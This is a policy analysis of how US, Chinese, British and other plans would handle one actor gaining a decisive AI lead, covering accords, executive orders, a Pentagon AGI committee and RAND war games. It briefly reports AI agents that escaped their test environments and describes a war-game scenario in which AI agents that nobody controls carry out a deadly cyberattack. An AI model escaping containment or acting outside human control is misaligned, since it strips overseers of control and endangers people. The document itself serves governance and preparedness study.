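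On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the participants as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, and SpaceX's AI division, xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

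The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, auditors might catch a company whose AI was out of control. They would have less reason to object to a company whose AI worked perfectly and had put it far ahead of everyone else, because the accord's controls cover safety, not what a company may do with its lead.

### The case for leaving the plan unwritten

The companies have a serious argument for not publishing detailed terms for a defeated China. Altman thinks AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions alone, and Amodei wants checks on both companies and governments. A company that published such terms would be claiming an authority nobody had given it, and it would frighten the Chinese government into racing harder or attacking first. On this view, companies should help keep power dispersed so that none of them can ever dictate terms.

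Both executives also have reasons to doubt that early precautions will prove useful. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and now considers the worry misplaced. Amodei says that if a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, unimportant ones may well take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The American occupation of Germany supports their doubts, since its detailed economic instructions lasted about two years.

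These are good reasons for a company not to write a constitution for the world, but weaker reasons not to write rules for itself. A company would need an aftermath plan only if the goal of dispersed power had failed. Changing circumstances also affect some commitments more than others. Anthropic can't know which safety tests will matter in 2028, but it could already decide that no executive may use its models to attack a foreign data centre without lawful authority from an elected government.

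A modest plan might consist of a trigger and a few restrictions. For example, a company could promise to tell its board and named officials within a week if its best internal model seemed to be a year ahead of every known rival. It would also promise not to use the model against a competitor or a foreign state, or to build a more capable model, until they had responded. OpenAI already wrote a trigger of this kind in its stop-and-assist clause, though it left itself to judge when the trigger had been met. An outside evaluator could make that judgment instead.

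If a company kept such a promise, a rival government that learned of the notice might attack while it still could. The company would therefore have to keep the notice secret, and the public would have to trust that it had been sent. The officials who received it would also need to know what they were allowed to do next.

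## What governments' plans contain

American officials have few public instructions for what to do if one company's model is a year ahead of every rival. The US government has published a strategy for winning the AI race, several orders on military and cyber uses of AI, and a safety accord with six companies. Congress has told the Pentagon to study AGI. China and Britain have proposed international rules. No government presents any of these as a plan for the aftermath of a decisive lead, but several of them contain parts of one.

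### What the Action Plan means by winning

In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House wrote in July 2025 that the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The comparison doesn't help with planning, because landing on the Moon gave the United States no power over the Soviet Union and so no terms to offer it. The satellite system of the 1960s would have been a better precedent, because the United States had to negotiate control of it with its partners.

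The plan promises that winning the AI race will bring Americans "a new era of human flourishing", along with prosperity and security. It doesn't explain how the government would divide the gains or how anyone would know the race was over. If winning means having the largest AI ecosystem, the race never ends, because a rival could always overtake the leader later. A government that defines winning this way has no obvious time to start planning for the aftermath, and might not notice that its lead had become decisive.

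The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also describes a race in its January 2026 AI strategy, but the lead it wants to build on is in the military use of AI (Department of War, 2026). By that measure, the United States could be ahead even if its models were no better than China's.

### What the orders of 2026 add

On June 2, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on the most capable models. It addresses the problem of whom to protect first, which Anthropic faced with Mythos Preview. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may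 work with officials to choose those partners. The order also tells federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including these models where appropriate.

This is useful aftermath planning because it names a decision-maker, a test and some of the first beneficiaries. But the scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days also count back from a release, and a company with a decisive lead might not release its best model. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model it is still building, but it doesn't have to.

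The test measures how dangerous a model is, not how far ahead it is. If three companies had equally good hacking models, the order would cover all three, although none had a lead. The order might not cover a model that was two years ahead of its rivals at AI research but ordinary at hacking.

Three days later, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), companies need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, and authority over such systems runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), adds that agencies must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's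 policy.

NSPM-11 therefore settles who decides, and by what authority, for AI that the military already uses. An elected president has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's managers, at least among Americans. But the memorandum removes a check, since a company that thought a president was misusing its model couldn't switch it off. Amodei's proposal to give a judge or review panel an off switch would keep a check without leaving it to the company.

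The White House promises never to use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans or to censor free speech. Congress and the courts determine what is unlawful, so the strength of this promise depends on them. The White House also wants to maintain "technological overmatch against every adversary". Taken literally, this would mean keeping the American lead forever, which would rule out the kind of promise that might persuade China to accept a settlement.

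NSPM-11 also tells agencies to buy from several companies so that they don't depend on one. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. Having several suppliers should limit each one's bargaining power while their models are about equally good, but if one company pulled far ahead, the other seven would be poor substitutes.

### A task force without legal powers

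The one-page accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September does little to fill these gaps. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

In early October, Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others, but has no budget or legal authority.

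A company that discovered a huge lead would at least know whom to call. The task force couldn't give the company orders, but its members run agencies with their own powers. Ferguson's FTC, for instance, was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. As a consumer protection agency, the FTC can punish a company for misleading its customers, but it is poorly suited to deciding what the company may do to China.

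Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. The leading company would probably be a member and so help write its own rules, much as AT&T tried to do, but without the public commissions that controlled AT&T's prices.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Officials now have to use the same term for ordinary software and for a machine that could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so any future rule that takes effect when superintelligence arrives will need its own definition of the term.

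### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has done more than the White House to make officials think about AGI. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Congress, 2025). Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, required the defence secretary to establish such a committee by April 1, 2026, under the name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

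The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes the group as "top brass". Its members have enough rank to get a plan adopted, which the small offices that planned for postwar Iraq lacked. But the law gives the State Department no seat, although that department would presumably have to negotiate any settlement with China.

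Under the text passed by the U.S. Congress, the committee has six duties:

- to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI;
- to forecast how current and emerging technologies could lead to AGI;
- to assess how adversaries might develop and use it;
- to analyse how putting such AI into military networks would affect future commanders;
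- to write a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, including ways for people to override it;
- to develop defences against adversaries who use it.

The committee therefore has to consider what the United States should do if China reaches AGI first, but not how the United States should treat China if it gets there first itself. The committee's work on oversight could still help with the aftermath. If it decided which orders an AI must refuse and who could override the AI, those rules would also apply to a president with a decisive lead.

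It is unclear whether the committee has met. The law requires it to meet at least every three months, so if it was set up on time, it should have met at least twice by December 2026. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce these meetings. The first document it must publish is a report on the committee's findings, which is due by January 31, 2027, and may have a classified annex. The committee's legal basis expires eleven months after that deadline.

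Members of Congress have tried to influence its agenda. In March, Senator Jim Banks sent the Pentagon a list of questions, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked whether AI that improves AI could give one side "an enduring AI lead". He also asked how large the Pentagon currently estimates the gap with China to be, how China might sabotage American AI, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre. He requested a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days.

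Answering these questions would give a government a much better idea of whether its lead was decisive. But Banks didn't ask what the United States would do with an enduring lead of its own. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon to study and prepare for the consequences of AGI for national security.

Congress has made the aftermath of AGI partly the responsibility of the committee's members, who all have other jobs. Stanley (2026), who leads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, described its work in *Written Statement for the Record* as equipping the department's most demanding operations. An official whose main task is to deliver AI quickly has little time to plan for a victory that may never happen.

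### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND has been running "Day After AGI" exercises to find out what officials would need in an AI crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president. Ten to 16 people play the officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

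*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session works. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss options and advise the president on a response. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. The facilitator then asks what they think of their earlier advice. RAND analysts search the notes for the judgments that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wished they had.

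By late 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the project. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND has published separate reports on these three scenarios:

| Scenario | Sessions | The crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI; an American company then claims to have built it | Ways to check technical claims; a framework for working with AI companies |
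| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, officials learn that AI agents nobody controls carried it out | Fast attribution; resilient infrastructure; a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Better disease surveillance and early warning |

Two Moonshots is the scenario most relevant to a decisive lead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on its six sessions. Players first learn from American intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

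Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Many recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. Players disagreed about what would happen if China built AGI first. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

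The belief that the winner takes all may weaken the procedures for deciding how to use a victory. In 2003, President Bush dropped the plan for an Iraqi Interim Authority over lunch without hearing from his secretary of state. An official who thinks a few weeks could decide who dominates the world would have a much stronger excuse for leaving people out of such a decision.

The exercises don't show that the belief caused the advice, though. Someone who already distrusts China might be more likely both to expect a decisive advantage and to favour aggressive measures. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that intelligence agencies expect any lead to fade within six months, and telling the other half that the agencies expect it to last. If the groups told that it would last gave much more aggressive advice, the belief would probably be the reason.

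### What the exercises can and can't show

RAND rightly presents these exercises as preparation rather than prediction, and they are good at revealing what is missing. In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, players wanted to know who had carried out the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They considered preparing for conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but needed China's help to shut down networks if it was a rogue AI. Real officials would very likely face the same problem, so it makes sense to improve attribution now.

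The exercises are much weaker evidence of what a real president would do. The players risk nothing, the meeting lasts two hours, and many players have never advised a president. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone also plays an American official, so China reacts only as the scenario specifies. If players recommend sabotaging a Chinese project, no other team decides whether to retaliate.

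The published exercises also stop after the second turn, which in Robot Insurgency is about a week into the crisis. Some groups discuss a longer period, but they look back at what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. Smith and colleagues expect AI policy to develop mainly through crises, which is a good reason to practise for one. But this focus on crises also means that Two Moonshots ends around the time the aftermath would begin, with an American company claiming AGI and no settled arrangement for who controls it.

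A third turn could be set six months later. The company's system works, and China, a year behind, offers to stop its own programme in return for inspections and a share of the benefits. Players would have to say who could accept the offer, whether the company had to agree and what would happen if China cheated. A game can cover an aftermath, as Central Command's 1999 war game on Iraq did when it explored what would follow Saddam's fall.

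### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic have already disagreed over who controls a leading American model. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude, the company's AI, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

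Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

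Both sides have a serious argument. A military can't rely on a weapon that its supplier might alter during a war, and voters didn't choose Anthropic to set defence policy. But mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are among the uses of AI that could let a president escape voters' control. If no supplier can refuse these uses, somebody else must be able to, such as a court that can inspect how the military uses the model.

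The rulings address whether the government may avoid Anthropic's products, not whether it may take them over, so they don't decide who would control a model with a decisive lead. A supply-chain designation makes sense against a supplier the Pentagon can replace. If Anthropic were two years ahead of everyone else, the designation would leave the Pentagon without the best AI, and Anthropic would still have it. The government would then need the company's cooperation or a law to compel it, like the one it used to take over AT&T's network in 1918.

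The dispute also matters for American plans to win a race against China. The Action Plan describes America as a single competitor, but the country's leading AI companies and its government disagree about what the technology is for. A company with a much larger lead would have more power to insist on its own view.

### China's proposals

China gives other countries more attention in its public proposals. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 declared that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, opposed exclusive blocs that hold others back, and called for an international institution under the United Nations. In July 2025, China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai.

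These documents partly address how to deal with rivals and share the gains. China would oppose technological blockades and help developing countries build up their own AI. This offer could appeal to countries that would still be outside Amodei's coalition of democracies.

China's proposal for equal rights to AI is also what one would expect from a country that is behind. China gives up little by proposing this while American companies have the best models and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. If China took a decisive lead, the same principles would require it to help potential rivals catch up, and it has offered no penalty or outside control that would hold it to them. The United States faced the same doubts in 1946, when it promised to give up its atomic bombs at a later stage. China's offer would be more convincing if China gave up something at once, for example by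 admitting inspectors to its largest data centres.

### Britain, Canada and Europe

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that people must always control AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

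The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact would have broader support than a coalition of American allies. Disclosure and independent checks could also give everyone earlier warning of a large lead. But the central principle is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which humans must stay in control. A government could satisfy that principle while using a perfectly obedient AI to dominate every other country. The compact would need a second principle, such as that no government or company may control the most powerful AI alone. The countries with a chance of gaining that control would be the hardest to persuade.

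Countries that don't expect to win can plan what to ask of the country that does. Canada has worked on national security scenarios for advanced AI with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In one of them, "Hyperpower", a single country has pulled far ahead. Canada couldn't dictate terms to that country, but it might offer electricity and sites for data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI or a say in how the leader uses it. As with the Dutch and Taiwanese chip companies, Canada's bargaining position is strongest before the leader has finished building.

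RAND Europe's *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* calls for a European preparedness plan, which implies that Europe doesn't yet have an adequate one. Stan notes that the European Union did ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI in May 2026. The convention commits its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it lets them exempt activities that protect their national security. A government with a decisive lead would almost certainly claim that exemption.

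### Three governments and six questions

The table covers official American documents, China's initiative and action plan, and Britain's proposed compact. It leaves out Canada's scenarios and the call for a European plan, because neither commits a government to anything.

| Question | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The president, for military AI; mostly companies otherwise | States, through the UN and a new organisation | People, but it isn't clear which people |
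| By what authority? | The constitution and elections; voluntary agreements with companies | The consent of sovereign states | An agreement among G20 governments |
| What about rivals? | Stay ahead of every adversary | No exclusive blocs or blockades | The same principles for everyone |
| How are gains shared? | Prosperity for Americans, with no method of division | Help for developing countries | A general commitment to beneficial uses |
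| When does exceptional power end? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What if the plan fails? | Defences against an adversary's AGI, which the Pentagon committee must still develop | No answer | Disclosure of incidents, but no fallback |

The United States has the clearest answer about who decides, and China offers the most to countries without advanced AI. However, it is easier for China to be generous because it doesn't have the lead, so its answers are more likely to change if it wins. The American answer seems more stable because the president already commands the armed forces, but it offers little to anyone outside the United States.

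None of the three governments has set an end date for a decisive lead, although Congress set one for the committee that studies AGI.

### Secret plans

Any of these governments may have a better plan that it hasn't published, so a blank in the table means only that there is no public answer. The US government kept its 1948 policy on atomic war secret, and it would have good reason to hide a plan for dealing with a defeated China. The June order's tests of AI models are classified, and the Pentagon committee may put its most important conclusions in a classified annex.

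The evidence against a detailed secret plan is weak. Banks wouldn't have needed to ask the Pentagon for such basic information if it had already given Congress a full assessment. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises, who included current and former senior officials, thought the United States hadn't done the thinking needed for a response plan. But officials who knew of a secret plan couldn't have mentioned it in the exercise, and a plan for a rogue AI would differ from a plan for a victory.

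A classified order could settle some questions, such as who may authorise an attack on a data centre or what to do if a lead disappears early. But the people carrying it out would have to know about it, and General Zinni says Central Command forgot its own war game on Iraq within a few years. A secret promise to share the gains or give up power by a certain date would be nearly worthless, because China couldn't rely on it and American voters couldn't punish a president who broke it.
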